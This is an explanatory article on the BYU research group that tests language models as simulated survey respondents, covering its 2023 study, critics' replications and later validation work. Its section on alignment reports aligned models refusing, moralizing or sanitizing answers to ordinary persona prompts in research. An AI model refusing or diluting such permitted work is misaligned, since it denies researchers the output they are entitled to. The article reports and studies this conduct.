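# Ethan Busby and the BYU research group on language models and politics

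## The BYU group and its first test of simulated survey respondents

Ethan Busby is a political psychologist at Brigham Young University (BYU) in Provo, Utah. With the political scientists Lisa Argyle and Joshua Gubler and the computer scientist David Wingate, he studies uses of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in political research and conversation. The group became known for a 2023 paper in *Political Analysis*, which proposed that such a model could stand in for human survey respondents. The group has since studied how to check a model before relying on it, and has run experiments that use AI to help people discuss politics or to try to persuade them.

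Argyle combines political psychology with computational social science. Gubler works on reducing prejudice between groups and heads BYU's Middle Eastern Studies program. Wingate came from machine learning, with a doctorate from the University of Michigan and a postdoctoral post at MIT. Two more BYU computer scientists, Nancy Fulda and the doctoral student Christopher Rytting, joined them for the 2023 paper. Gubler lists six papers from 2023 to 2025 in *Publications* that all four core members co-wrote. By 2025 the collaboration had become the Social Science and AI Lab (SAIL), with students from both fields. Argyle remains on its research team but now works at Purdue University, which announced in its *Political Science News* that she had been appointed associate professor.

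Busby studies what extremism in democracies is and what encourages or discourages it among the public and political leaders. According to BYU's *Ethan Busby* profile, he earned his doctorate at Northwestern University and taught at Clemson University before coming to BYU. He co-founded the lab. According to SAIL's *Ethan Busby* profile, political psychology guides his use of AI, and he uses AI to test theories from political psychology.

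He also brought the survey data that became the first human benchmark for the group's simulated respondents. The data came from "Pigeonholing Partisans" (2019), in which Busby, Jacob Rothschild, Adam Howat and Richard Shafranek asked Americans to describe ordinary Democrats and Republicans in their own words. People who thought of party supporters mainly in terms of personality traits were much more polarized than people who thought of issues or social groups. Busby, Howat and colleagues later wrote a book about these stereotypes, *The Partisan Next Door* (2021).

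### From prompt to simulated answer

A large language model (LLM) works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to each token in its vocabulary as the next one:

p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

The program draws one token from this distribution, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The text the user supplies at the start is called the prompt. *Out of One, Many*, the 2023 paper by Argyle, Busby and colleagues, illustrates the prompt's influence with the words "Can you come", after which "home" is a likely continuation and "bananas" an unlikely one. If "eat" replaces "come", "bananas" becomes more likely than "home". A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favors the most likely tokens. When it is near zero, the program almost always picks the most likely one.

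A base model has been trained only to predict text. Most people now use aligned models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions and to be helpful, honest and harmless. This training makes rude or prejudiced text less likely, including text that some real survey respondents would write. *Human Preferences in Large Language Model Latent Space* (2025), a study of how models link simulated voters to parties, found that alignment significantly changes the survey answers a model generates.

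The group used GPT-3, a base model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), which OpenAI released in 2020. Several generations of models have since replaced it, so its scores are no guide to how a current model would perform. Argyle discusses some of her research on such uses of LLMs in social science in *Experimental Possibilities of Generative Language Models*, a recorded talk of about half an hour.

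### Algorithmic fidelity and silicon samples

Discussions of bias in AI usually treat it as a single fault that runs through a whole system. Argyle and colleagues argued that GPT-3 had many biases, some of them opposed to one another, and that a suitable prompt could bring out the outlook of a particular group. They called the property they were looking for algorithmic fidelity: how accurately the links between ideas, attitudes and social background in a model's output mirror those in human groups. They did not claim that a model could simulate any given individual. A model with enough fidelity for research should, they proposed, meet four criteria:

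1. **Social science Turing test.** People cannot tell the generated responses from human ones.
2. **Backward continuity.** People who read a response can infer key parts of the background that went into the prompt.
3. **Forward continuity.** The response follows naturally from the prompt in form, tone and content.
4. **Pattern correspondence.** Ideas, demographics and behavior relate to one another in the output as they do in comparable human data.

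They set no passing threshold for any of these and asked for repeated support across datasets, measures and groups. Whether a given match is close enough is therefore a matter of judgment, and they described their own matches in favorable terms such as "remarkable" and "stunning".

A second problem was that the people whose writing filled GPT-3's training data were no cross-section of American voters. So the group never asked the model how people in general vote. For each real respondent in a survey they wrote a backstory, a short first-person description giving age, party, religion and so on, and used it as the prompt. The resulting set of simulated respondents is a silicon sample. With V for a vote and B for a backstory, the share of a vote in the population is

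P(V) = Σ_B P(V | B) P(B)

The model supplies only P(V | B), the probability of a vote given a background. The survey supplies P(B), how common each background is.

As an invented example, suppose a model gives people under 45 a 30% chance of voting Republican and older people a 60% chance, and that the younger group wrote 80% of its training text. Asking the model about voters in general would then yield about 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 60% = 36%. If the electorate splits evenly between the two groups, the reweighted answer is 0.5 × 30% + 0.5 × 60% = 45%. Reweighting cannot correct a wrong conditional probability, though. If older people actually vote Republican 70% of the time, the true share is 50%, but the silicon sample still gives 45%. The method therefore depends on P(V | B), which has to be checked against human data.

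### Four words about Democrats and Republicans

The first of the paper's three studies repeated "Pigeonholing Partisans" with GPT-3. The original survey had asked people for four words describing Republicans and four describing Democrats. The group took the 2,107 respondents with complete background information, built a backstory for each from ideology, party, race, gender, income and age, and had GPT-3 write the two lists. For the backstory of a young, upper-class white man who was conservative and strongly Republican, GPT-3 described Democrats as "Liberal", "Socialist", "Communist" and "Atheist". The survey and GPT-3 together produced 7,675 usable lists, 3,592 from people and 4,083 from GPT-3, and the group hired 2,873 people through the survey platform Lucid to judge them.

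The judges thought humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's lists, a difference well within chance. They correctly guessed the writer's party for 59.5% of the human lists, and the party in GPT-3's backstory for 52.2% of its lists. Random guessing among Republican, Democrat and Independent would be right 33% of the time.

Four words give a judge little to go on, so the near-tie on the first question was easy to achieve. The ratings of content are more informative. Judges found the two sets about equally positive and extreme, and personality traits were the most common kind of content in both. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues report in *Supplementary Materials* that GPT-3's lists were 5.8 percentage points less likely to mention traits and 7.8 points more likely to mention social groups, gaps many times larger than their standard errors. The gaps are modest, but they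 involve the distinction between traits and groups that Busby and his co-authors had tied to polarization in 2019. A researcher with only the silicon sample would have ranked the kinds of stereotype correctly but somewhat underestimated traits, the kind that mattered most.

The GPT-3 side of the study cost $29. The group has since repeated it on newer models.

### Votes in three presidential elections

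The group's second study used the 2012, 2016 and 2020 editions of the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running survey of US voters. Each backstory included up to ten items: race, gender, age, ideology, party, interest in politics, church attendance, whether the person discussed politics with family and friends, feelings on seeing the American flag, and state of residence. The flag and state items were unavailable for 2020. Each backstory ended with words such as "In 2016, I voted for".

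The group calculated each predicted vote from GPT-3's probabilities for the next token, without having the model write an answer. The researchers added up the probabilities of tokens that referred to the Republican candidate ("Trump", "Donald", "Republican" and so on), did the same for the Democrat, ignored all other tokens and rescaled the two totals to sum to one. The resulting probability of a Trump vote was 96% for a white, churchgoing 29-year-old man from Louisiana with a strong Republican identity, and 25% for a white 30-year-old woman from Mississippi who was slightly liberal and leaned Democratic. To compare the model with real votes, the group counted any probability above 50% as a Republican vote.

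| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Correlation, all respondents | Same vote, all respondents | Correlation, pure independents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 0.90 | 85% | 0.31 |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 0.92 | 87% | 0.41 |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 0.94 | 89% | 0.02 |

The correlations are tetrachoric, which means they estimate how closely two yes-or-no variables would correlate if each came from splitting an underlying continuous scale in two. This measure gives higher numbers than some alternatives. Cohen's kappa, which discounts agreement expected by chance, was 0.69, 0.73 and 0.77 for the same three years.

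GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it could not have contained the outcome of the 2020 election. The model could still predict individual votes from backstories, but its estimate of the overall vote share was off by six points, the largest error of the three elections.

GPT-3 clearly failed to predict the votes of pure independents, who lean toward neither party. In 2020 it matched their votes 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Argyle and colleagues reasonably point out that such voters are hard for anyone to predict, since they are the most conflicted about the two candidates and the least interested in politics. But in the other subgroups too, GPT-3 was more accurate where party affiliation better predicts the vote. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans in every year and between 74% and 82% among weak ones.

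Argyle and colleagues used the 2016 data to test how much of the result came from including party and ideology in the backstory. They removed items from the backstory one or two at a time, a procedure called ablation. GPT-3 could predict the vote from either party or ideology, and party was the better predictor. Including some items, such as state of residence, slightly reduced accuracy. Without party and ideology, the other eight items together still predicted the vote better than any single item. The group took this as a sign that GPT-3 was combining several pieces of information. They published these results as a bar chart without giving the numbers.

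In *Are Large Language Models (LLMs) Good Social Predictors?*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) measured accuracy on a similar test with GPT-3.5, a later model. With the full backstory, it predicted 90.82% of 2016 votes correctly. Without party and ideology, its accuracy fell to 61.60%, in a sample that split 51.9% to 48.1%. They also trained a random forest, a standard statistical classifier, on 80% of the respondents. Its accuracy fell from 90.29% to 69.22% in the same comparison.

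Yang and colleagues read the drop as evidence that earlier work had overrated LLMs. They are right about the headline accuracy, most of which comes from two items that nearly reveal the vote. But the random forest also lost 21 points, so much of the drop reflects how poorly the remaining items predict anyone's vote. GPT-3.5's own shortfall is the roughly eight points by which it trailed the random forest, which had been trained on thousands of real survey answers. With the full backstory, GPT-3.5 matched the random forest without being given any of those answers. It reproduced the link between party and vote accurately, as GPT-3 evidently did too, but was less accurate on the weaker links between the vote and church attendance or age.

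A model's predictions can also mislead when the strong cues are removed. In *Towards More Accurate US Presidential Election via Multi-step Reasoning* (2024), which also used ANES respondents, leaving out their placement on a conservative–liberal scale moved the predicted Trump share to 63.25% for 2016 and 30.14% for 2020. Both errors favor that year's winner, as one would expect if the model were relying on the known outcome. Argyle was cautious from the start about where the method would work, telling The Daily Universe in *BYU study suggests AI can predict election outcomes* that GPT-3 did well on national partisan elections but that she was unsure how it would do elsewhere.

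### Twelve questions at once

The third study tested GPT-3 on more than vote choice. The group chose twelve ANES questions from 2016, covering demographics, attitudes and political behavior, and wrote each prompt as an interview transcript. Each transcript gave one respondent's real answers to eleven of the questions, and GPT-3 supplied the twelfth. Repeating this for every question and all 4,270 respondents took more than 50,000 prompts. For the analysis, the group merged turnout and vote choice into one item and kept only the roughly 1,780 respondents with complete answers.

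The comparison rests on Cramer's V, which measures how much the answer to one question reveals about the answer to another. It runs from 0 (nothing) to 1 (everything):

V = √( χ² / (n × min(r − 1, c − 1)) )

χ² measures how far the cross-table of answers to the two questions departs from what we would expect if the answers were unrelated, n is the number of respondents, and r and c are the numbers of possible answers to the two questions. For every pair of questions, the group calculated V once from human answers alone and once with GPT-3's answer in place of one of the human ones. The mean difference was 0.026.

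That figure understates GPT-3's errors because it averages the differences with their signs, so a link that GPT-3 made too weak cancels one that it made too strong. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, went back to the original data and found a mean absolute difference of 0.05. That is about a third of the average human association in the supplement's tables, which is about 0.16. Some errors were much larger. The link between interest in politics and discussing politics had a V of 0.40 among people and 0.16 when GPT-3 answered the question about discussion. GPT-3 did broadly reproduce the ordering of strong and weak links, and Cummins reports a correlation of 0.72 between the human and GPT-3 sets of values.

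The proportions giving each answer were another matter. Argyle and colleagues tabulate them in the supplement:

| | ANES respondents | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean age | 50.1 | 35.5 |
| Men | about 50% | about 80% |
| Graduate degree | about 20% | 0.2% |
| Voted for neither Clinton nor Trump | about 10% of voters | about 50% of voters |

An error like the one in the last row could not have shown up in the vote study, because the group had discarded every token that did not point to one of the two main candidates. Pattern correspondence concerns relationships between variables, so a model can satisfy it and still get the proportions wrong. A pollster needs the proportions and could not use such a sample without correcting it.

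The outcome also depends on the researcher's choices. Argyle and colleagues varied the temperature and found little change between 0.7 and 1.0, but near zero GPT-3 identified every respondent as white. Cummins reran the study on 500 of the respondents with four later models, using 66 combinations of model, settings, prompt style and background information. In the 53 combinations that gave enough usable answers, the correlation with the human pattern ranged from 0.23 to 0.84, with a median of 0.58. The average miss was never below 0.08, so GPT-3, at 0.05, still had the closest match by that measure. The later models were all aligned, which may be part of the reason, though the smaller sample could also have widened the gap.

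Based on the three studies, the group recommended using silicon samples to test question wording, find relationships worth studying further and plan analyses before paying for human respondents. The paper goes further in places, stating that models with enough fidelity can be used "prior to or in the absence of human data". Busby described a narrower role in the 2023 BYU News article *Can AI predict how you'll vote in the next election?* "It's about augmenting our ability rather than replacing it," he said, adding that surveys of artificial personas should not replace surveys of real people.

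## Whether simulated respondents can replace real ones

The 2023 paper called language models "surrogates for human respondents". If researchers try out questions on a model and then put them to people, that description is consistent with Busby's comment to BYU News about not replacing real surveys. But the paper also allowed for using a model with no human survey afterward. In that case the description and the comment conflict, because the model's answers are the only evidence of what people think.

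Busby's colleagues were more open to replacement, though Argyle thought major polling firms would probably not switch to purely synthetic polls. Wingate told The Daily Universe that the researchers were working out how far models can replace humans in surveys, and that using models instead of people could help with taboo subjects such as racism. BYU News also mentioned simulating populations that are hard to reach. Human data on such subjects and populations are scarce, which makes simulation attractive but leaves researchers little to check the model against.

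Other social scientists were bolder. Grossmann, Feinberg and colleagues wrote in *AI and the transformation of social science research* (*Science*, June 2023) that LLMs "may supplant human participants for data collection", and cited the BYU paper on the algorithmic fidelity this would require. They argued that simulated participants could at least generate hypotheses for researchers to confirm in people. They saw most promise in studies that would be dangerous or impractical with human subjects, such as research on online sexual predators. They also warned that models learn from cultural products, which may record folk psychology rather than how people behave.

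### Averages, spread and subgroups

In 2024 James Bisbee and colleagues published a critical test of the idea. They gave ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5 Turbo, the characteristics of 7,530 ANES respondents from 2016 and 2020. For each respondent, they asked it 30 times to rate social and political groups on a "feeling thermometer" from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They then compared its ratings of 11 groups with the real respondents' ratings.

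ChatGPT's simulated averages were fairly close to the human ones. The groups ranked in largely the same order, and every simulated average fell within one standard deviation of the human average, though that is a lenient margin because a standard deviation on such a scale can exceed 20 points. The match was worse within each party, where the personas' feelings toward parties and ideological groups were often 10 to 20 points more extreme than those of real partisans. The personas also differed from one another much less than people do. This may be partly because ChatGPT is an aligned model, unlike the GPT-3 used in the BYU study.

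Low variety matters because researchers use the spread of answers to judge how precise an average is. The standard error of an average is

SE = s / √n

where s is the standard deviation of the answers and n the number of respondents. As an invented example, 400 people whose ratings have a standard deviation of 30 give a standard error of 30/20 = 1.5 points. If 400 simulated respondents have a standard deviation of only 15, the standard error is 0.75. The margin of error shrinks from about ±3 points to about ±1.5, although nobody has learned anything more about the public. Adding simulated respondents narrows the margin further and does nothing to correct an average that is wrong.

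The same flaw spoils the planning of studies. Bisbee and colleagues asked how many partisans a researcher would need to detect a rise since 2012 in the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other one. For a 99% chance of detecting it, the required number is roughly

n ≈ (1.96 + 2.33)² × (s / d)²

where d is the size of the rise. The ANES data gave a rise of 7.8 points and a standard deviation of 31.4, which calls for about 300 people. ChatGPT's data gave 12.5 and 16.1, and Bisbee and colleagues calculated from these that 33 people would be enough. With 33 real people, the researcher would have had less than a one-in-three chance of detecting the rise. This objection therefore reaches even one of the modest uses the BYU group had recommended.

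Bisbee and colleagues also ran 22 regressions, which estimate how each characteristic, such as age or party, relates to a rating when the others are held constant. Of the coefficients from ChatGPT's answers, 48% differed significantly from the human ones, and 32% of those, or about 15% of all coefficients, had the opposite sign. With thousands of respondents, even a small difference can be statistically significant, so the 48% figure is a poor guide to the size of the errors. The reversals are more troubling, though some may involve relationships that were close to zero.

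Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had raised a related problem in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), which found that model output matched the attitudes of some groups better than those of others. A silicon sample is vulnerable to this because its total combines predictions for people of different backgrounds. Errors for different groups may cancel out in the national figure, but they remain in the estimates for each group.

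### Predicting the results of experiments

The most favorable early evidence came from experiments rather than opinion polls. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, a 2024 working paper, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 preregistered survey experiments on nationally representative US samples, with 105,165 participants. They had GPT-4 simulate Americans' answers under each experimental condition and took the difference between conditions as the predicted effect. Across 476 effects, the correlation between predicted and actual results was 0.85. It was 0.90 for unpublished studies that could not have been in the training data, so memory of published results does not explain the accuracy. GPT-4 did at least as well as human forecasters.

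A correlation shows whether larger predictions go with larger effects, so a model can score well on it while getting every size wrong. If three messages shift opinion by 1, 2 and 3 points and a model predicts 2, 4 and 6, the correlation is a perfect 1. GPT-4 made this kind of error. In a commentary on the study, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026, Steve Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, pointed out that the predicted effects were about twice the real ones. A campaign could use such predictions to choose between two messages but not to decide whether either is worth the money. Bickley also noted that averaging GPT-4's predictions with human forecasts was more accurate than using either alone.

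Simulations were less accurate at predicting who responds to a treatment than whether people respond at all. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025), a defense of the approach, acknowledges that GPT-4's correlations were low for field experiments and for differences in effect by gender or ethnicity. Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern when they repeated 154 psychology experiments with GPT-4. According to *The AI interviewer*, the model reproduced 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions, cases where one factor changes the effect of another.

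Chen, Hu and Lu (2025), in *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models*, got better results outside surveys, predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments with 78% accuracy. Predictions were less accurate for experiments about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. But all 276 experiments came from well-known economics research, so some of the results may have been in the models' training data.

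Junsol Kim and Byungkyu Lee tried to improve the model itself by fine-tuning it, or training it further, on real survey answers so that it could estimate the opinions of small groups and individuals. This helped, but the model was still often inaccurate on questions missing from the survey data. Morris (2025), in *Your Polls On ChatGPT*, quotes their finding that on those questions it came within three points of the true population share only about 12% of the time.

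In *Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments* (2025), Kolluri, Wu and colleagues applied the idea on a larger scale, with 2.9 million answers from 400,491 participants in 210 experiments. They report a 36% improvement in how closely the model's predictions matched human answers in studies not used in training. This kind of fine-tuning requires a large amount of human data, so it gets more use out of old surveys but does not remove the need for them.

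### The group's reply

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, argue that results conflicted because researchers had tested different things under the name "silicon sampling". Their 2023 study looked at averages and at links between demographics and attitudes. Bisbee and colleagues looked at variance, Santurkar and colleagues at subgroups, and Kim and Lee at narrow groups and individuals. They write that success on one of these is unlikely to imply success on the others. What counts as success depends on the target of inference, which is what a study is meant to support a conclusion about.

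The 2023 paper never claimed that a model could predict a particular person's answer, so a model's failure to do so is not evidence against it. Low variance also doesn't matter to someone who wants only an average and takes the margin of error from elsewhere. But the group had recommended simulated data for planning studies, and planning requires a realistic variance.

The reply that critics measured something else does not work against the regression results. Argyle and colleagues name the links between demographics and attitudes as their target, and Bisbee and colleagues tested those links directly. The group could fairly answer that ChatGPT is not GPT-3 and that a thermometer rating is not a vote, but that would be a different argument, about how far the 2023 finding extends.

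Nor can the group treat subgroups as someone else's target, because its own method depends on accurate predictions for people of each background.

The reply also weakens the group's boldest early claim, that models could be used "in the absence of human data". Argyle and colleagues now hold that success at one task does not guarantee success at another, even one that seems comparable. If so, GPT-3's good predictions of presidential votes do not justify trusting a model on a subject for which no human data exist. The group has in effect given up using models this way, at least as a source of findings, and moved to the position Busby took in 2023.

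### Tests from 2025 and 2026

In *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, Li and Ji (2026) ran a large test of the claim that one success does not imply another. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. Three models simulated each participant's belief in climate change, support for climate policy and pro-environmental action. Li and Ji separately measured how closely the simulated answers matched the real ones and how closely the simulated effects of the messages matched the real effects.

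A model that predicts average opinion more accurately can still be worse at predicting a message's effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose average support is 60 among people who saw no message and 62 among those who did, a true effect of 2 points. A model that gives 50 and 52 misses both averages by 10 points but gets the effect right. Another model gives 60 and 66, which is much closer on both averages, but its estimate of the effect is 6 points, three times the true effect.

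The models' errors on individual answers averaged 24 to 26 points on a 100-point scale. Two ordinary regression methods trained on human answers did about as well, at 23 to 24 points. The models' estimates of the effects were off by about 9 points, compared with about 4 for the regressions. Across countries, accuracy on answers was almost unrelated to accuracy on effects, with a rank correlation of 0.10.

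Choosing a prompt because it matches individual answers well could make the predicted effects less accurate. When Li and Ji added examples of answers from similar people to the prompt, all three models matched individual answers better, but the error in the predicted effects grew in eight of nine comparisons. For one model's predictions of pro-environmental action, it rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. A researcher without experimental data would have picked that prompt and been unable to detect the larger error.

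One problem was that the simulated people acted on their beliefs too consistently. The correlation between belief and action was 0.11 among real participants and 0.39 in GPT-4o-mini's simulation. All three models tested (GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) were small and well behind the best of 2026, so stronger models may not make errors of the same size. Whatever the size of the errors, realistic answers are not enough to show that an estimated effect is right.

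Simulated opinion polls have mostly done poorly in recent tests. The Pew Research Center built digital twins, simulated versions of particular people based on information about them. Smith (2026), in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*, reports that the twins estimated public opinion poorly, with especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults. *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*, a companion chapter, adds that the twins exaggerated differences between demographic groups and nearly all gave the same answer to some questions. Bisbee and colleagues had found similar faults in ChatGPT. Gupta (2026), in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research*, describes another study in which digital twins failed to reproduce the views of the people they were modeled on.

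Models do not misrepresent the same groups in every study. According to Bickley, models in the *Nature* study were more accurate for white and Republican samples. Black respondents fared worse in both that study and Pew's, but Republicans did well in the *Nature* study and badly in Pew's. The *Nature* study measured responses to experimental treatments and Pew measured opinions, so a researcher cannot assume that a model that represents a group well in one kind of study will do so in another.

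Repeating a simulation does not ensure that it matches human responses either. Steffen Jahn and colleagues ran a survey on plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with three human samples and 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the synthetic samples became good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming equally good at reproducing human ones. Their stability shows only that the model is consistent, although stable results are usually reassuring in survey research.

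The polling firm Verasight, which sells surveys of real people and so has an interest in the outcome, reports a similar weakness on unfamiliar questions. In Morris's 2025 test, the best model estimated President Trump's approval at 39%, compared with 42% among real respondents. But 59% of simulated respondents favored limiting local zoning rules to allow more housing, compared with 28% of real ones. On that question, 29% of real respondents answered "don't know", which none of the simulated ones did. Later simulations in *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, by Morris, Leff and Enns, came within 2.1 points on Trump approval but missed by as much as 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Newer models did not help, and increasing the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 points to 6.7.

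The best recent result in favor of AI prediction comes from economics. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) asked models to forecast the results of studies from the plans researchers had registered before running them. She used only studies whose findings came out after a model's training data ended, which left 862 forecasts from 21 papers for GPT-6 Astra. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecaster who always guessed the average effect in the other papers.

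Astra's mean squared error was 0.021, compared with 0.035 for guessing the average and 0.040 for always guessing zero. This comparison matters more than the error itself, because economic interventions usually have small effects, which makes small errors easier to achieve. The models also improved over time, since the older GPT-5.1 had an error of 0.030 on the same papers. Astra's forecasts showed no sign of GPT-4's twofold exaggeration. A line fitted to forecasts and results had a slope of 0.86, where 1 would mean that the two rose by equal amounts.

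Vivalt's models, however, forecast a study's result directly from its description, as an expert would, instead of simulating respondents. Her findings are strong evidence that AI can predict average effects, but they don't show whether simulating many respondents is a good way to do it.

### Forecasts, measurements and mixed samples

By late 2026, AI had a good record at forecasting average effects in experiments and a poor one at standing in for the public in opinion surveys. *Frontiers in Making up People* (Recht 2026), a skeptical essay, suggests a reason to keep the two apart. A forecast concerns an outcome that has yet to happen, such as a count of ballots, and can be made without interviewing anyone, whereas a measurement has to be tied to something that exists now. An election forecast built on simulated voters can be checked against the result on election day. A simulated poll on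 zoning can be checked only by asking people about zoning, which requires running the human survey anyway.

Some researchers have stopped looking for a substitute and combine the two kinds of data. In *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data* (2026), van Loon and Kanopka judge silicon sampling unreliable as a replacement for people and study ways of using model predictions alongside human answers. The simplest version starts with the model's average prediction for a large population, then corrects it using a smaller group of people who were really asked:

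estimate = average prediction for everyone + average of (real answer − prediction) among those asked

If the model predicts an average of 60 but its predictions are on average 5 points too high for the people surveyed, the corrected estimate is 55. When those people are a random sample, the correction removes the model's bias on average, however large that bias is.

The margin of error now depends on how much the model's mistakes vary from person to person. In the earlier example, 400 people's answers had a standard deviation of 30, which gave a standard error of 1.5. If the model's mistakes have a standard deviation of 24, and predictions are available for a very large population, the standard error falls to 24/20 = 1.2. A survey without the model would need 625 people to match that. This gain is real, unlike the false precision of a silicon sample, because researchers measure the spread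 of the mistakes by comparing predictions with actual answers. If the mistakes vary more than the answers do, this simple version is less precise than ignoring the model.

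## How the group tests a model before using it in research

Mixed samples correct a model's mistakes after it has answered, but a researcher first has to choose a model, and companies do not build theirs with social science in mind. *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research* (Lyman, Hepner and colleagues, 2025) examines one consequence. Alignment training discourages prejudiced text, which a chatbot could spread on a huge scale, but a researcher who simulates how voters see their opponents needs the model to reproduce the prejudices voters hold. Busby, the paper's corresponding author, wrote it with Argyle, Gubler, Wingate and two more BYU computer scientists, Alex Lyman and Bryce Hepner.

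Alignment training usually starts with examples of instructions and suitable responses, including some refusals of offensive requests. Later the model produces several responses to one request, an evaluator (usually a person) marks the better ones, and training makes responses like those more likely. As a side effect, the model's probabilities no longer match how often things occur in its training text. In its 2023 vote study, the group read each vote directly from GPT-3's next-token probabilities. The same procedure would give less meaningful numbers with an aligned model.

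### One prompt, two kinds of reply

For their first study, Lyman and colleagues took six openly available models from Google, Meta and Mistral AI, each in a base and an aligned version. Every prompt gave a persona, a group and an attitude toward that group (like, dislike or neither). The personas and groups came from gender, race, religion, sexuality and political party, with favorite color as a harmless comparison. Each of the 12 models answered 450 combinations once, which made 5,400 replies. Filled in, the template looks like this:

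> I am a White person. I like Asian people. When asked my opinion on Asian people I reply:

A model that stays in character adds a short opinion, such as "I like them." One aligned model answered a prompt about Asian people with "It's great that you appreciate and respect people of Asian descent!" It then warned against stereotypes and suggested praising Asian people's "strong work ethic", which is a stereotype. Another reply was a refusal: "I cannot provide a response that promotes discriminatory or racist beliefs."

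| Replies that | Base models | Aligned models |
|---|---|---|
| refused the task | 2% | up to ten times as many |
| moralized, on the same prompt | about 1% | about 40% |
| spoke as an AI assistant | under 1% | up to about two-thirds |
| matched the attitude in the prompt | nearly 80% | about 20 points fewer |
| said something negative about the group | about a third | about 9% |

Aligned models tend to respond to a sentence rather than continue it as a base model does, so the researchers also gave them instructions. The first version told the models to complete the sentence, and a fuller version added that they should not editorialize or answer as an AI assistant. The last two rows of the table show results with the fuller version, which reduced the share of replies where the model talked like an assistant to almost a quarter, but refusals became more common.

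A third of the prompts expressed dislike, and the base models were negative about that often. The aligned models lost most of that negativity. They differed little from the base models when the persona liked the group, and were slightly more consistent when the persona was neutral. An aligned model would therefore bias a study of prejudice by removing hostile answers, making the simulated public look kinder than the real one.

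The size of the problem also varied by topic in ways that are hard to guess. For political party, there was almost no gap between base and aligned models in giving an opinion or keeping to the stated one, which is good news for the group's research on politics. The gap for favorite color was one of the largest. When Lyman and colleagues repeated all the prompts but asked for opinions about cargo shorts, the aligned models did slightly better.

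This first study measured how well models followed the prompt and did not compare their answers with people's. A model could do well by repeating the attitude stated in the prompt. Lyman and colleagues present the test as an inexpensive way to rule out models that cannot do the task before comparing the others with people.

### Repeating the four-word lists

For that comparison, they went back to the descriptions of ordinary Democrats and Republicans. Each model wrote one list about each party for each of 1,322 respondents from the original survey. Refusals fell to less than 0.1% for both kinds of model, although the topic was again what people think of social groups.

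Five of the six base models wrote four words as asked but then kept writing, some with more of the persona's background and one with a list about the other party. Most aligned models stopped after four words, but one added a sentence of explanation to each. A small Gemma model mostly gave a single word in both versions, and the group left it out of the results.

Alignment brought some answers closer to the human ones. Like people, the aligned models mentioned social groups less than the base models did. The writer's party was also easier to guess from their lists, and for every model but one, alignment brought the rate of correct guesses closer to the rate for human lists. But the aligned models were too positive, and they differed from people in extremity even more than the base models did. Both people and the base models used negative and extreme words more often about Republicans than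 about Democrats, and alignment shrank this difference. That is an error in a study of polarization, though a company might see the smaller gap as fairer.

Some of these differences may come from the prompts. The base models received a backstory in the first person, while the aligned models received it in the second person with an extra instruction. Lyman and colleagues also acknowledge that neither kind of model matched people closely, a less favorable assessment than the group gave GPT-3 on the same task in 2023. They chose models and prompts to isolate the effect of alignment, so the result does not show how well the best available simulation would perform.

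The group prefers neither base nor aligned models in general, because the better choice depends on the task. They would expect an aligned model to be better at following a fixed format, such as a list of four words. A base model may be better at producing hostile opinions, and a researcher can test this without human data by counting how often each candidate model complies. A researcher who wants to reproduce the spread of opinion in a population should compare several models' answers with those of real people, even if they can afford only a small human sample.

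All of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Outsiders also cannot run the paired test on the leading commercial models, because the companies do not offer the unaligned versions, as Lyman and colleagues note of OpenAI and Anthropic. Alignment training is known to reduce variety in models' answers. Pew's digital twins gave near-identical answers to some questions, which fits that pattern but does not show that alignment training was the cause.

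### What one failure or success proves

In *Arti-"fickle" Intelligence*, Argyle and colleagues turn this case-by-case advice into general rules. Validation means checking that a model does a task well enough to support the researcher's conclusion, so the right check depends on the target of inference, or what the researcher wants to learn about. A researcher who uses a model to simulate voters is learning what the model can do, and has to compare it with real voters. If the model instead writes arguments for people to read, the researcher is learning about those people and only has to check that the arguments are the ones the experiment called for.

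A model may fail a task for any of four reasons, each with its own remedy:

1. **No language model can do it.** The researcher needs a different tool, at least until better models arrive.
2. **The chosen model cannot do it.** A larger model, or one with different training data, might.
3. **Alignment gets in the way.** A different model, a reworded request or further training may help.
4. **The prompt is poor.** The researcher should rewrite it and test again.

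One success shows that a language model can do a task, but one failure proves little about language models in general, because the prompt may be at fault. Argyle and colleagues warn against blaming the technology for a bad prompt, and also against endlessly rewriting prompts for a task that no model can do. A judgment that models can't do a task may soon be out of date. In April 2025 they gave complex reasoning as an example of something models struggle with, and it has since become a strength of the best ones.

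A weakness of the rule is that a researcher can always blame the prompt when a model fails. Someone who tries fifty prompts may also find one that works by luck. The paper doesn't specify when to stop, though it calls for researchers to report what they tried.

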